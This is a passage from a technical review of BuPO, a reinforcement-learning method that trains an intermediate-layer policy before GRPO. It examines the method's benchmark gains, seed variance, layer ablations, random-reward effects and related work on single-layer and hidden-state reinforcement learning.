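| OctoThinker-3B | +1.0 | +3.1 |
| OctoThinker-8B | +3.7 | +4.8 |

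On Qwen3-8B, BuPO scored slightly below GRPO on MATH500 (87.76 against 88.05), and its gain over GRPO came from AMC23 and AIME24. On OctoThinker-3B, the two methods tied on AMC23 and AIME24, and nearly all of BuPO's gain came from MATH500.

Neither weighting is clearly right. MATH500 is the easiest of the four benchmarks for Qwen3-8B, which leaves less room for improvement. AIME24 has only 30 problems, a small sample of mathematics even if a model answers each one many times. Qwen3-4B's gain of 4.7 points on AIME24 is equivalent to reliably solving 1.4 more problems.

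### How stable the gains are

Tan and colleagues state that all their results are averages over three random seeds, but the values in their separate three-seed rerun differ from those in the main table.

The main table most likely reports one run per method, so the separate rerun is the better guide to how much the results vary. On each AIME set, a model answers 30 questions 32 times each, so its score in a single run must be a multiple of 1/960. Qwen3-8B's 54.06% on AIME24, for example, is 519/960. An average over three runs would be a multiple of 1/2,880, and only a third of those are also multiples of 1/960. The same reasoning applies to AMC23, where 40 questions and 16 tries give 640 answers. All 24 scores for GRPO and BuPO on AMC23 and the two AIME sets are possible single-run scores. If they were averages over three runs, the chance of all 24 fitting this pattern would be about one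 in 280 billion.

Across three training runs, the AIME24 scores for each of the two Qwen3 models had a standard deviation of at most 1.4 points, so the difference between two single runs would have a standard deviation of up to 2.0 points. BuPO leads by 4.7 and 4.6 points on AIME24, a little over twice that, so luck in training is unlikely to explain both leads. But three runs give only a rough estimate, and the smaller leads elsewhere are less certain. On AIME25, for example, the lead for Qwen3-8B is 0.8 points, or eight more correct answers out of 960.

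BuPO's score for OctoThinker-3B on AIME25 is 0.42 in the main table but 3.86 in the seed table, or about 4 correct answers out of 960 compared with 37. Random variation in the sampled answers is very unlikely to explain this gap, so either the training runs turned out very differently or something in the evaluation changed. Tan and colleagues do not explain it. Replacing 0.42 with 3.86 would raise the model's four-test average by 0.86 points, nearly as much as BuPO's lead over GRPO on this model, so the OctoThinker-3B results are weak evidence about the method.

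The comparison of 30, 50 and 70 IPA rounds uses the same four tests as the main results. Choosing a setting by its test scores tends to inflate that setting's results, and plain GRPO has no equivalent setting. The gap between 30 and 50 rounds is so large that 30 would have scored higher on any reasonable validation set, but this is less certain for 30 against 20.

### Several tries per question

BuPO had higher Pass@K than GRPO at every K from 1 to 256 on Qwen3-8B and both OctoThinker models, and on Qwen3-4B at every K except 256. The largest gains were on the OctoThinker models, where BuPO led by 7.48 and 7.93 points at K = 256, averaged over the four tests.

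These gains are much larger than the same models' gains in Avg@K, especially for OctoThinker-3B. Its AIME24 accuracy was 0.63% with either method, or 6 correct answers out of 960. BuPO seems to have spread the model's correct answers over more problems, since Pass@256 is far higher when six correct answers fall on six problems than when they all fall on one.

Pass@256 is also sensitive to rare successes. If only one of 300 answers to a question is correct, the formula gives 1 − 44/300, so a single lucky answer can raise the question's score from 0 to 85%. Lucky answers are a real possibility on the AIME, where every answer is a whole number from 0 to 999. Someone guessing uniformly would be right at least once in 256 tries on 23% of the questions. A model whose guesses vary more will therefore score higher at K = 256 even if it is no better at mathematics.

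BuPO is likely to make answers more varied. Tan and colleagues found that the output policy's entropy rose during the IPA phase on the OctoThinker models, which they interpret as a larger space for exploration. Checking the reasoning in the correct answers to the hardest questions would show how many of the extra successes were guesses. The Qwen3-4B results are easier to interpret. BuPO led at small K but lost its lead at K = 256, which suggests that it made the model more reliable on problems that the GRPO-trained model could also solve occasionally.

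### Tests outside the training domain

All the training problems were in mathematics. Tan and colleagues also ran seven tests that they call out-of-domain, and BuPO's average was 1.83 points above GRPO's in one comparison and 0.62 in the other. However, two of the seven tests are also in mathematics. A three-point gain on each of those two would by itself raise the average by 0.86 points, which is about half of the larger gain and more than the smaller one.

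BuPO shows no sign of harming other abilities more than GRPO does, but there is little evidence that its benefits transfer. Transfer matters for the claim that IPA rebuilds the foundations of a model's reasoning, because better general reasoning at layer 6 should also help with science or logic questions. If layer 6 has only become a better fit to the vocabulary and format of mathematical solutions, the gains would be mostly in mathematics.

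### What happens when the first phase is too long

The benefit turns into damage within twenty rounds. The table shows Qwen3-4B after different amounts of IPA at layer 6, each followed by GRPO.

| Training | AMC23 | MATH500 | AIME24 | AIME25 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67.66 | 80.29 | 23.20 | 18.60 | 47.44 |
| GRPO alone | 76.88 | 82.41 | 32.19 | 28.85 | 55.08 |
| 30 rounds of IPA, then GRPO | 81.09 | 84.90 | 36.88 | 31.15 | 58.51 |
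| 50 rounds of IPA, then GRPO | 62.66 | 79.00 | 14.17 | 12.60 | 42.11 |
| 70 rounds of IPA, then GRPO | 14.14 | 25.20 | 0.21 | 0.00 | 9.89 |

After 50 rounds of intermediate-layer training followed by GRPO, the model scores lower than it did with no training, and with 70 rounds it loses most of its ability to do mathematics. GRPO alone raised the untrained model's score by 7.6 points.

The damage appears first on hard problems. After 50 rounds, the model is only 1.3 points below the untrained one on MATH500 but has lost more than a third of its accuracy on AIME24. This may be because harder problems need longer solutions. If the damage adds a 2% chance of an error that ruins the solution at each step, a ten-step solution fails an extra 18% of the time and a fifty-step solution an extra 64%. Testing only on easy problems could therefore miss most of the harm.

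The table supports Tan and colleagues' conclusion that IPA helps only in moderation, but it doesn't establish the best amount because it includes no results between 0 and 30 rounds or between 30 and 50. The narrow margin for error is the method's most serious weakness in practice. A user with a new model or a higher learning rate would not know the limit in advance, and exceeding it could ruin the whole run. The rise in perplexity that Tan and colleagues observed under IPA alone might serve as a warning, but no published experiment uses it to decide when to switch.

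### Why GRPO may not repair the damage

The GRPO phase failed to correct the damaged model, even though it rewards right answers directly and can change every layer. A likely reason is that the model learns nothing from a group of eight wrong answers. This is an inference, since Tan and colleagues do not report how many groups had only wrong answers after IPA.

The next table shows how quickly the signal disappears, assuming the model has the same chance of success on each of the 128 questions in a batch.

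| Success rate per answer | Groups with all eight answers wrong | Groups of 128 that can teach something |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 10% | 115 |
| 5% | 66% | 43 |
| 1% | 92% | 10 |
| 0.2% | 98% | 2 |

A model at the bottom of the table would get useful feedback on two questions per round, from one correct answer to each. Training would also reinforce any strange or repetitive text the damaged model wrote before reaching that answer.

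Such groups are common even without damage. *P^2O* (2026), which trains a model together with its prompts, collected 1,980 hard problems in its first pass through DeepMath-5K, a training set of the same kind. It froze the model and sampled six answers to each. On problems where all six were wrong, adding an optimised template to the question changed how the model generated its answers enough to produce some correct ones. This restored the learning signal by providing successes to reinforce.

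The explanation fits the run with 70 rounds better than the run with 50. The 50-round model finished with 79% on MATH500, so it can't have been short of mixed groups by the end of training, but it still scored below the untrained model. It may have started the GRPO phase in a much worse state, made little progress for many rounds, and still been improving when training stopped. Or GRPO may have converged on a workaround for the damaged layers that is good enough for easy problems. The remaining rounds may also have been too few to undo the effects of IPA at a learning rate of one in a million.

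The reward curve and the share of mixed groups in each round would separate these possibilities. A slow start followed by a steep rise would point to a lack of signal, and a plateau would point to lasting damage. Another test would be to start the GRPO phase with easier problems. If the damaged model then recovered fully, the missing signal was the cause.

### Whether the reward has to be correct

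Some Qwen models improve even when the reward has nothing to do with the answer, so a gain on a Qwen model may not depend on the reward being correct. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a survey of errors in reward programs, describes the best-known case. Training Qwen2.5-Math-7B with random rewards raised its MATH-500 accuracy by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 for correct rewards. Llama and OLMo2 models improved little or got worse under random rewards, and the Qwen gains largely vanished on AIME 2025.

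*Checking the Checkers* sets out three competing explanations. The first is that clipping may reinforce the model's existing habits, such as code-style reasoning, which happen to help on these problems. The second is that the model may have seen the test during pre-training. Given the first 60% of each problem, Qwen2.5-Math-7B could reproduce the rest for 54.6% of MATH-500, compared with 3.8% for Llama3.1-8B. On a clean benchmark, only correct rewards gave stable gains. The third explanation attributes the effect to the model's strength, on the grounds that the clipping bias is too small to matter and that some models outside the Qwen family also improve.

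*Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) cites experiments in which random rewards did not consistently improve reasoning and sometimes made it worse. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) finds that the results depend heavily on which checkpoint of a model the training starts from. Early checkpoints barely improved with either correct or random rewards. Later ones improved with correct rewards, and some runs with random rewards also reached high accuracy when they started from checkpoints in mid-training, an extra stage of pre-training. When two checkpoints were trained on the same answers with the same random rewards, the later and stronger one gained more on average.

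These findings are not about Qwen3 or BuPO, and by themselves they do not undermine a comparison between BuPO and GRPO. Both methods start from the same model and use the same problems, so a contaminated test would help both. But BuPO could still have an advantage because it draws out more of what the model already remembers. All four tests are older than Qwen3, so it could have seen them in pre-training. The DeepMath training set was filtered to remove overlap with benchmarks, but that does not affect what Qwen3 saw earlier. On the newest test, AIME25, BuPO's gains for the two Qwen models (2.3 and 0.8 points) are smaller than on AIME24 (4.7 and 4.6). Contamination would produce this pattern, but with 30 questions per test it could easily be chance.

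The OctoThinker results are somewhat reassuring because these models descend from Llama, which improves little with random rewards. OctoThinker-8B gained 4.6 points on AIME25 and 2.2 on AIME24. But OctoThinker models are Llama models that have had mid-training on mathematics, and *Probe with Participation Trophies* found that random rewards begin to work at that stage. Tests written after the models' release would show whether memory explains the gains, and a run with random rewards in the IPA phase would show how much rewarding correct answers contributes.

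### Replication and a close relative

No one seems to have published an independent replication of BuPO. Attempting one would be fairly easy, because the code from Tan and colleagues includes scripts for both GRPO and BuPO in which a user sets the layer and the number of IPA rounds.

*OISD* (Liu, Jacob and colleagues, 2026) lists GRPO and BuPO scores for the same models and tests as Tan and colleagues, and the two sets of scores match to the last digit. New training runs would not produce identical scores, so the ones in *OISD* must have been copied and are not a replication.

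OISD is the closest thing to outside evidence that training an intermediate layer helps. It selects the layer by the BuPO rule but trains it differently. GRPO acts on the last layer throughout training, and two additional terms act on the intermediate layer. One compares the intermediate layer's logit-lens distribution with the model's final distribution, and the other compares the attention patterns of the two layers. In both terms, a positive advantage pulls the intermediate layer toward the last layer, and a negative advantage pushes it away. The last layer is a fixed target, so these terms do not pull it toward the intermediate layer.

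This resembles the implicit imitation term in the IPA objective, but OISD makes the imitation explicit and always keeps the reward on the final output.

| Model | GRPO | BuPO | OISD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 55.08 | 58.51 | 64.75 |
| Qwen3-8B | 64.23 | 66.36 | 66.72 |
| OctoThinker-3B | 18.58 | 19.59 | 19.91 |

If these results hold up, IPA's damage would come more from dropping the final objective than from supervising an intermediate layer. But there are reasons for caution. Liu and colleagues took the GRPO scores from another paper, so any difference in software, training length or evaluation could appear as a gain for OISD. The Qwen3-4B result looks odd because OISD brings that model to 90.99 on MATH500, above the 89.38 it gives the larger Qwen3-8B. OISD's lead over GRPO also falls from 9.7 points on the smaller model to 2.5 on the larger. On the other two models, OISD beats BuPO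 by less than half a point, well within the variation between runs.

The evidence that BuPO improves final answers therefore comes from a single group's runs. It is strongest for Qwen3-4B, where BuPO beat GRPO on all four tests. The group used models with at most 8 billion parameters and trained them only on mathematics problems. The Qwen3 models ran in non-thinking mode, so it is unknown whether the gain holds when they reason at length before answering, as people usually have them do on hard problems.

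## Whether the gains come from the internal objective or from which layers change

The first phase of BuPO differs from ordinary GRPO in two ways. It applies the reward to π^l instead of the output policy, and it updates only the layers up to l, along with the embedding and unembedding matrices. Either difference could produce the higher scores. If the gains come only from concentrating updates in certain layers, ordinary GRPO with different learning rates for different layers would produce them too, without an internal policy.

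### Two controls with the ordinary objective

Tan and colleagues ran two versions of GRPO that treat layers differently but score only the output policy. One freezes every layer up to the BuPO layer, and the other trains the whole model but cuts the learning rate to a tenth above that layer. The scores are averages over the four mathematics tests.

| Training | Qwen3-4B | OctoThinker-3B |
|---|---|---|
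| GRPO on all layers | 55.08 | 18.58 |
| GRPO with layers up to l frozen | 55.65 | 17.70 |
| GRPO with a lower learning rate above l | 58.12 | 17.95 |
| BuPO | 58.51 | 19.59 |

On Qwen3-4B, the lower learning rate achieves 89% of BuPO's gain over GRPO without any internal objective. The remaining gap of 0.39 points could easily be chance, since the three-seed rerun suggests that the four-test average has a standard deviation of about 0.2 points for BuPO and 0.5 for GRPO, if the tests vary independently. Reweighting learning rates therefore very nearly matches BuPO on this model, although Tan and colleagues conclude that it is "insufficient to match BuPO".

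The two methods could reach similar scores in different ways. BuPO leaves the upper layers unchanged for 30 rounds and then trains them at the full rate, whereas the control seems to train them at a lower rate for the whole run. Lowering the rate in 30 of 36 layers also keeps the model closer to its starting point, which might help by itself because the objective has no KL penalty. A run with a lower rate in every layer would test this, but the comparison doesn't include one.

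Tan and colleagues included a frozen-layer control to test whether BuPO benefits merely from emphasising lower layers. Freezing those layers does the opposite, so the control doesn't test this. However, Qwen3-4B scored slightly higher with its first six layers frozen than with ordinary GRPO, so GRPO doesn't need to change those layers to achieve its usual gain.

On OctoThinker-3B, the controls test something different because the chosen layer is so close to the output. The lower learning rate affects only the last one or two of 28 layers, so that run is almost ordinary GRPO. The frozen version trains only those layers, and perhaps the unembedding matrix, yet recovers 95% of GRPO's improvement over the untrained model. Much of that improvement may consist of learning to finish a solution and present the answer properly, since the untrained model averaged only 1.68%.

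Some evidence from outside reinforcement learning suggests that emphasising lower layers can help. Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Freeze Deep, Train Shallow*, continued pre-training a model with the Qwen3-0.6B architecture and tested it on C-Eval, a Chinese exam benchmark. Training only the shallow layers worked best, followed by training all layers, then training only the deep ones. This agrees with the learning-rate result on Qwen3-4B, although pre-training on new text is a different task from reinforcing a model's own answers.

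### The choice of layer

Tan and colleagues also repeated BuPO with different layers in the first phase. The boundary layer, which they choose using the entropy of the feed-forward networks, ranked highest on all four models.

| Model | GRPO alone | BuPO at the boundary layer | BuPO at other layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, 36 layers | 55.08 | Layer 6: 58.51 | Layer 26: 57.98; layer 35: 58.34 |
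| Qwen3-8B, 36 layers | 64.23 | Layer 6: 66.36 | Layer 21: 53.56; layer 35: 60.66 |
| OctoThinker-3B, 28 layers | 18.58 | Layer 26: 19.59 | Layer 16: 6.89; layer 6: 4.43 |
| OctoThinker-8B, 32 layers | 24.11 | Layer 30: 27.79 | Layer 16: 4.03; layer 6: 4.27 |

On Qwen3-4B, the choice of layer hardly matters. All three layers beat GRPO by about three points, and the half-point spread between them is within the noise. Layer 35 scored highest on AMC23 and MATH500, which is odd because 300 rounds of IPA at that layer made the same model's answers long and repetitive. Thirty rounds were evidently too few to cause this, or few enough for GRPO to repair it.

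On Qwen3-8B, starting at layer 21 lowers the score by 10.7 points compared with GRPO, and starting at layer 35 lowers it by 3.6. On the OctoThinker models, starting at layer 6 or 16 eliminates most of the improvement GRPO would have produced. OctoThinker-8B ends at about 4%, compared with 3.75% before training. These models solved few problems to begin with, so a small drop in accuracy could leave nearly every group of eight answers without a correct one.

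With three candidates per model, random guessing has a 1 in 81 chance of picking the best layer on all four models. That figure overstates the evidence for the boundary rule, because Tan and colleagues present the rule as a pattern that the best layers turned out to share. A cruder rule, "early in Qwen, late in Llama", fits the table just as well. The ablation also leaves out neighbouring layers, such as 4 or 9 in Qwen3-8B, so it can't show that the exact boundary matters. Tan and colleagues varied the number of IPA rounds only at layer 6 of Qwen3-4B, so other layers may have done badly because they needed a shorter first phase.

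"Bottom-up" accurately describes BuPO's schedule, which trains an internal layer before the output, but it is misleading about where the gains come from. In the OctoThinker models, the internal layer BuPO trains is almost at the top of the network, and training one near the bottom ruins the run. On Qwen3-4B, a late layer works about as well as an early one. Only the Qwen3-8B results support the idea that reasoning should be rebuilt from the lowest layers upward.

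IPA at the second-to-last layer changes nearly all the weights that GRPO changes, so comparing the two comes close to testing the objective by itself. BuPO gained 3.3 points over GRPO at layer 35 of Qwen3-4B, 1.0 on OctoThinker-3B and 3.7 on OctoThinker-8B, but lost 3.6 at layer 35 of Qwen3-8B. The objective therefore seems to have an effect, though not always a good one. At this depth the effect has little to do with early reasoning, so it must come from other differences between IPA and GRPO, such as the missing normalisation, the element of imitation and the skipped last layer.

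Qwen3-4B thus gains about three points from either a new objective with nearly the same weights or new learning rates with the same objective. Perhaps both changes fix the same weakness in the GRPO baseline, which used one set of hyperparameters for every model. The baseline's average over three seeds was slightly lower still, at 54.7, so it wasn't just an unlucky run.

### Training one layer at a time

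The opposite experiment keeps the ordinary objective and varies only which weights are trained. In *Is One Layer Enough?*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2026) trained one layer at a time with reinforcement learning and froze the rest of the model, including the embedding and unembedding matrices. The gradient still passes backward through the entire network, so each layer is trained to improve the final output.

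They define the contribution of layer k as

C(k) = (S_k − S_base) / (S_full − S_base)

where S_k is the test score after training only layer k, S_base the score before training and S_full the score after training every layer. A contribution of 1 means that one layer recovered the whole gain. Qwen3-8B-Base, for example, averaged 58.0% on four mathematics tests before training and 66.5% after full training. Training layer 16 alone brought it to 67.1%, so C(16) = 9.1/8.5 = 1.07. Training layer 0, the lowest, brought it down to 53.7%, a contribution of −0.51.

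Zhang and colleagues tested seven models. They trained the Qwen3 models on mathematics problems with GRPO. For Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B they used Dr. GRPO, a variant that doesn't divide by answer length or standard deviation. They trained the two Instruct models on household tasks simulated in ALFWorld, a text environment, using GiGPO, an algorithm for agents that act over many steps. Layers are numbered from 0, so the sixth layer is layer 5.

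| Model | Number of layers | Best contribution | Weakest contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B-Base | 28 | 1.14 (layer 10) | 0.28 (layer 24) |
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 36 | 1.06 (layer 16) | 0.66 (layer 2) |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 36 | 1.07 (layer 16) | −0.51 (layer 0) |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 28 | 1.01 (layer 14) | 0.42 (layer 23) |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct | 28 | 1.02 (layer 14) | 0.25 (layer 24) |
| Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct | 36 | 1.01 (layer 18) | 0.17 (layer 4) |
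| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 28 | 1.05 (layer 16) | 0.33 |

In the last three models, only some layers were trained. The best layers lie roughly 40 to 60% of the way through the network. On Qwen3-1.7B-Base, the layers ranked similarly on a second mathematics dataset (rank correlation 0.76) and on programming problems (0.59).

Training one layer matched full training in all seven models, so the claim that it can do so is well supported. It is less certain that one layer can beat full training. The contribution of 1.14 is a lead of only about one percentage point, because full training added just 6.7 points on that model. Five of the model's 28 layers scored above 1. If all five were equal to full training and scores varied by 0.4 points, the best of them would lead by about half a point by chance.

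The same amount of weight change can contribute much more to the gains in one layer than in another. Full training of Qwen3-1.7B-Base changed every layer's weights by a similar amount. When Zhang and colleagues trained layers individually, the weights of strong and weak layers again changed about equally. Tripling the learning rate changed the contributions of the five weakest layers by at most 0.02.

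They then used the rankings to train several layers together. On Qwen3-8B-Base, training only the ten best layers gave 69.1%, compared with 66.4% for all 36. The same four tests supplied both the rankings and the final scores, so some of this advantage may be selection bias. Choosing layers by position alone is less exposed to that problem, and training the middle five gave 68.2% on the 8B model. On the 4B model, it gave 64.8%, compared with 63.0% for full training. Ordinary GRPO can therefore gain two or three points just by restricting which layers change, about as much as BuPO gains over GRPO on the Qwen3 models.

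### How the two studies fit together

Zhang and colleagues find the middle layers best, while layer 21 of Qwen3-8B, 58% of the way up, was the worst place to start BuPO. These results don't necessarily conflict, because the experiments differ in more than the objective.

| | First phase of BuPO | Single-layer training |
|---|---|---|
| Distribution that the reward acts on | π^l | Output policy |
| Weights that change | All layers up to l, embedding and unembedding | One layer |
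| Length | 20 or 30 rounds, then ordinary GRPO | The whole run |
| Qwen3 starting models | Post-trained, in non-thinking mode | Base |

With the ordinary objective, a middle layer learns to produce what the fixed layers above it can use. IPA at layer 21 doesn't take the layers above into account, and it changes 21 layers at once. Training a layer on the output reward can work well even if training it to predict the next token directly works badly. The comparison doesn't show whether the harm in BuPO comes from the different objective or from changing more layers.

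The starting models matter as well. A base model has had no post-training, so reinforcement learning may partly teach it basic habits, such as stopping after the answer. Zhang and colleagues also cut answers off at 3,072 tokens, while Tan and colleagues allowed Qwen 7,168. The shorter limit rewards a model for learning to be brief. The post-trained Qwen3 models already have many of these habits, and the best layers to train for further improvement may be different.

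Experiments in *Layer Importance for Mathematical Reasoning is Forged in Pre-Training* (2025) suggest that post-training leaves the roles of layers largely intact. The experiments zeroed out one layer at a time and measured accuracy on mathematics problems. Zeroing out layer 23 in Qwen, or layer 15 or 18 in Llama, sharply reduced accuracy whichever post-training the model had received. But a layer the model needs is not necessarily a good one to train. Layer 23 had the lowest contribution in Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, although the two studies may have used different Qwen models.

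The single-layer results are moderately encouraging for the layers that BuPO uses. In Qwen3-4B-Base, every layer, including the sixth and thirty-fifth, recovered at least 0.66 of the full gain on its own. In Qwen3-8B-Base, the sixth layer lies between layer 2, which contributed 0.20, and layer 8, which contributed 0.78. Contributions towards the top vary by model. Layer 24 contributed 0.87 in Qwen3-4B-Base, where it is about two thirds of the way up, but only 0.28 in Qwen3-1.7B-Base, where it is close to the output. Layer 25 of 28 in Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B contributed 0.48.

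In both studies, the choice of layer matters little on the 4B model and a lot on the 8B model. Perhaps changes at almost any depth can produce the same improvement in Qwen3-4B. The pattern could also be coincidence, since there are only two models to compare and different layers do badly in each study.

None of the seven models is a Llama model. In OctoThinker-3B, the last one or two layers recovered nearly all of GRPO's gain, which doesn't fit the pattern of weak layers near the output. The middle-layer rule may therefore be specific to Qwen, or OctoThinker's improvement may be simpler.

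### A few changed tokens

It is easier to see why one layer might be enough if reinforcement learning changes very little. *Rethinking RL for LLM Reasoning* (Akgül, Kannan and colleagues, 2026) compared four pairs of models, each a base model and a version of it trained by reinforcement learning. Each base model wrote solutions to MATH-500 problems, always choosing its most likely token. At every position, the researchers checked which token the trained model gave the highest probability after the same text.

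The trained and base models ranked different tokens first at only 1 to 4% of positions. For a version of Qwen3-4B, the figure was 2.3%, or 11 to 12 tokens in a 500-token solution. At these positions, the trained model's top token was usually ranked second by the base model and almost always in its top five. The changes clustered where the base model was uncertain, with entropy 8 to 13 times higher than at other positions.

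Akgül and colleagues next generated text with the base model, but substituted the trained model's token wherever the two differed. This reproduced the trained model's accuracy exactly, as it had to, because the procedure always produces the trained model's own text. They take the match as evidence that these few tokens cause the whole gain. A second test is more informative because it could have failed. They made the substitution only where the base model's entropy exceeded a threshold, at 1.2 to 8.3% of positions. That matched the trained model on one pair, came close on another and helped substantially on the other two, so disagreements at positions where the base model was confident seem to matter less.

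These percentages would understate the change in a setting like BuPO's, where the model samples its answers at temperature 1. Suppose training raises the probability of the best token from 0.6 to 0.9 at ten critical positions. This method counts no changes because the best token was already the most likely one at all ten, but the chance of sampling it every time rises from 0.6% to 35%.

The correction also takes few parameters. For each trained model, Akgül and colleagues added an adapter, a set of low-rank weights in the attention modules, to the base model and trained it to imitate the trained model on 100 problems. It matched the trained model's accuracy with less than 0.5% of the base model's parameter count. One layer of a 36-layer model holds nearly 3% of the weights, so it should have room for a change of this size. But the adapter was spread across the attention modules, so its success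 doesn't show that any single layer is in the right place to make the change.

For BuPO, this makes it less likely that the model learns the useful corrections directly in the first phase. Because the distribution at layer 6 is nearly flat, IPA makes large updates at almost every token, including the 96% or more that need no correction. That phase more plausibly alters the model in some general way that affects the GRPO phase that follows. Many different changes to the network can also produce the same small correction, which would explain why such different changes to training all help Qwen3-4B.

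### An experiment that would isolate the objective

The missing control is ordinary GRPO restricted to the weights that IPA changes. A test with this control would compare three groups of runs that start from the same model, differ only in the first 30 rounds, and then continue with the same GRPO training on all layers.

| First 30 rounds | Distribution that the reward acts on | Weights that change |
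|---|---|---|
| Ordinary GRPO | π_θ | All |
| Restricted GRPO | π_θ | Layers 1–6, embedding and unembedding |
| IPA | π^6 | Layers 1–6, embedding and unembedding |

Comparing ordinary GRPO with restricted GRPO would measure the effect of which weights are trained, and comparing restricted GRPO with IPA would measure the effect of the objective. A fourth group that applies IPA to all the weights is unnecessary because IPA's gradient is zero above layer 6.

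If restricted GRPO reached about 58.5 on Qwen3-4B, the internal policy would be unnecessary for that model. If it stayed near 55 while IPA reached 58.5, the gain would come from the internal objective. The learning-rate control makes the first outcome seem more likely, but it slowed training in the upper layers without stopping it, and apparently did so for much longer.

The unembedding matrix needs separate treatment because it receives a different gradient under each objective. Repeating the restricted GRPO and IPA runs with the matrix frozen would show how much of any difference between them depends on training it. In Qwen3-4B this would also freeze the input embedding, which is the same matrix, so Qwen3-8B is a cleaner test. The choice of layer also mattered more in Qwen3-8B than in the other Qwen models, and Tan and colleagues did not run their layer-aware controls on it. Researchers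 should also record how far the weights move in each group, in case one objective trains faster.

The number of runs needed depends on the smallest difference worth detecting. If the four-test average varies by about 0.5 points between runs, three runs per group would be enough to detect a one-point difference at two standard errors. Detecting a 0.4-point difference, the size of BuPO's lead over the learning-rate control, would take about fifteen runs per group. At 13 hours per run on eight GPUs, that is about 200 hours per group.

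## Policies that act on hidden states instead of being read from them

Internal layer policies are read from hidden states, but the phrase "internal policy" can also describe a policy whose actions are changes to the hidden state:

H^l → H^l + u

Here the action is u, the change to the hidden state. The later layers process the changed state as usual and produce a token, so the token is a consequence of the action. Training raises the probability of changes that lead to reward, and the hidden state does not have to resemble a prediction over the vocabulary.

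The difficulty is that u has as many dimensions as the hidden state, and most random changes are useless. In *Emergent temporal abstractions in autoregressive models enable hierarchical reinforcement learning* (2025), Kobayashi, Schimpf and colleagues first learned a compact set of useful changes from demonstrations, then applied each one for many steps in a row. They call reinforcement learning on these changes internal RL. Their experiments use simulated movement, not language.

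### The sequence model and its tasks

In the first environment, an agent moves around a 7×7 grid with four walls and eight coloured cells, and must step on the colours in a set order. The episode ends if the agent enters a wrong colour or takes more than 100 steps. The second environment replaces the agent with a simulated four-legged robot, the "ant", which moves by applying forces to eight joints. In both, the reward is 1 for completing the whole sequence and 0 otherwise. The agent observes where the colours are but not the order in which to visit them.

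Kobayashi and colleagues trained a sequence model for each environment to predict expert agents' next actions, much as a language model predicts the next token. The grid model was a six-layer transformer, and the ant model was an eight-layer state-space model, a type of recurrent network. The training data contained no rewards or descriptions of the task.

The grid's colours are numbered from 0 to 7, and the pairs 0-1, 2-3, 4-5 and 6-7 are subgoals. Every training task combined three of these pairs. The test task, 0-1-2-3-4-5-6-7-0-1-2-3, was twice as long. None of its transitions between pairs appears in the training tasks, so a model that imitates the experts will rarely try them.

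A linear probe on the transformer's hidden states predicted the agent's current subgoal with an accuracy that rose from 30% to about 50% around the middle of the network. Perfect accuracy would be impossible, because an agent's first few steps toward one colour often lead toward another as well.

### How the controller learns when to switch

The controller multiplies the hidden state by a matrix U and adds the result back:

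H^l → H^l + U H^l

Kobayashi and colleagues began with one matrix per subgoal and used the true subgoal labels to choose between them. Activating the matrices in the right order solved the longer test tasks with a high success rate, while the sequence model stayed fixed. The controllers worked best near the middle of the network, even though the probe could still identify subgoals close to the output.

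They then built a network, the metacontroller, that learns the matrices and the switching times without labels. At each step t it does the following:

1. An encoder proposes a code z̃_t, a list of eight numbers drawn from a normal distribution. During this stage the encoder has access to the whole recorded sequence, including the future.
2. A switching unit computes a number β_t between 0 and 1, using only the past.
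3. The two combine into the current code, z_t = β_t z̃_t + (1 − β_t) z_(t−1).
4. A decoder turns z_t into the matrix U_t.

When β_t is 0, the old code stays in force, and when it is 1, the new proposal replaces it. The training loss at each step is

−log p(expert's action) + α × KL(proposal distribution, standard normal distribution)

The second term penalises every proposal that differs from a standard normal distribution. If β_t is 0, the proposal has no effect, so the encoder can leave it at the standard normal and incur no penalty. The encoder can therefore predict the expert's actions with the smallest penalty by specifying a code once per subgoal and holding it. β_t settled close to 0 or 1 and jumped when the expert changed subgoal, even though no term in the loss directly penalises switching.

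This worked only with a fixed sequence model. When Kobayashi and colleagues trained the model and metacontroller together, the metacontroller usually switched only once, at the start.

The learned codes transfer to new situations, though not reliably. A code that had led the ant to one colour, when applied partway through an episode with a different layout, raised the rate of reaching that colour from 23% to 36%. For a transition absent from the training tasks, the rate rose from 10% to 24%.

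### Reinforcement learning on the codes

The encoder cannot choose codes during a real episode because it needs information from later in the episode. Internal RL replaces it with a small policy network that picks a code from the hidden states so far. A threshold turns β_t into a decision to hold the current code or switch, and the policy picks a new code only at a switch.

| Stage | Training signal | What changes |
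|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | Expert actions | Sequence model |
| Controller training | Expert actions | Encoder, switching unit and decoder |
| Internal RL | Reward for completing the test task | New policy that picks codes |

Kobayashi and colleagues compared this with ordinary fine-tuning of the sequence model, using an algorithm close to GRPO. Sampling one action at a time, the pretrained model completed the test task about once in a million attempts. A batch of 1,024 attempts would have a 0.1% chance of containing a success, and without one every advantage is zero.

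Internal RL reached a high success rate in both environments, while ordinary fine-tuning failed to learn within a million episodes. CompILE, an older method that learns subtasks from raw observations instead of hidden states, also failed, as did internal RL with a sequence model trained jointly with the metacontroller. The plotted curves show medians over 30 runs. For the ant, they show the success rate divided by the expert's rate of 0.7, so a plotted value of 1 means that the ant completes 70% of episodes.

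These tasks suit the method unusually well because they consist of reusable subgoals in a new order, so Kobayashi and colleagues urge caution about the size of the advantage. In the ant environment, the metacontroller also learned from cleaner demonstrations than the sequence model did, and the ordinary baseline never received them. The cleaner demonstrations can't explain the whole difference, since ordinary fine-tuning also failed in the grid world, where both sets of demonstrations were clean.

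### Why fewer, longer actions help

Longer actions make a success easier to find. If each code reliably carried out one of the four grid subgoals, choosing six codes at random would complete the test task once in 4^6, or 4,096, attempts on average. A batch of 1,024 attempts would have a 22% chance of containing a success.

They also make it easier to learn from a success. When a hundred moves share one reward, training has to work out which of them mattered, and the random variation in every move adds noise. Kobayashi and colleagues show this by comparing two estimates of the same gradient. Suppose the policy picks one code for the whole episode by adding random noise ε, with variance 1, to its preferred code, and the episode ends with reward r. The gradient with respect to the preferred code can go through the individual moves or directly through the code:

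through the moves: r × Σ_t ∂ log π(move_t | code) / ∂ code

through the code: r × ε

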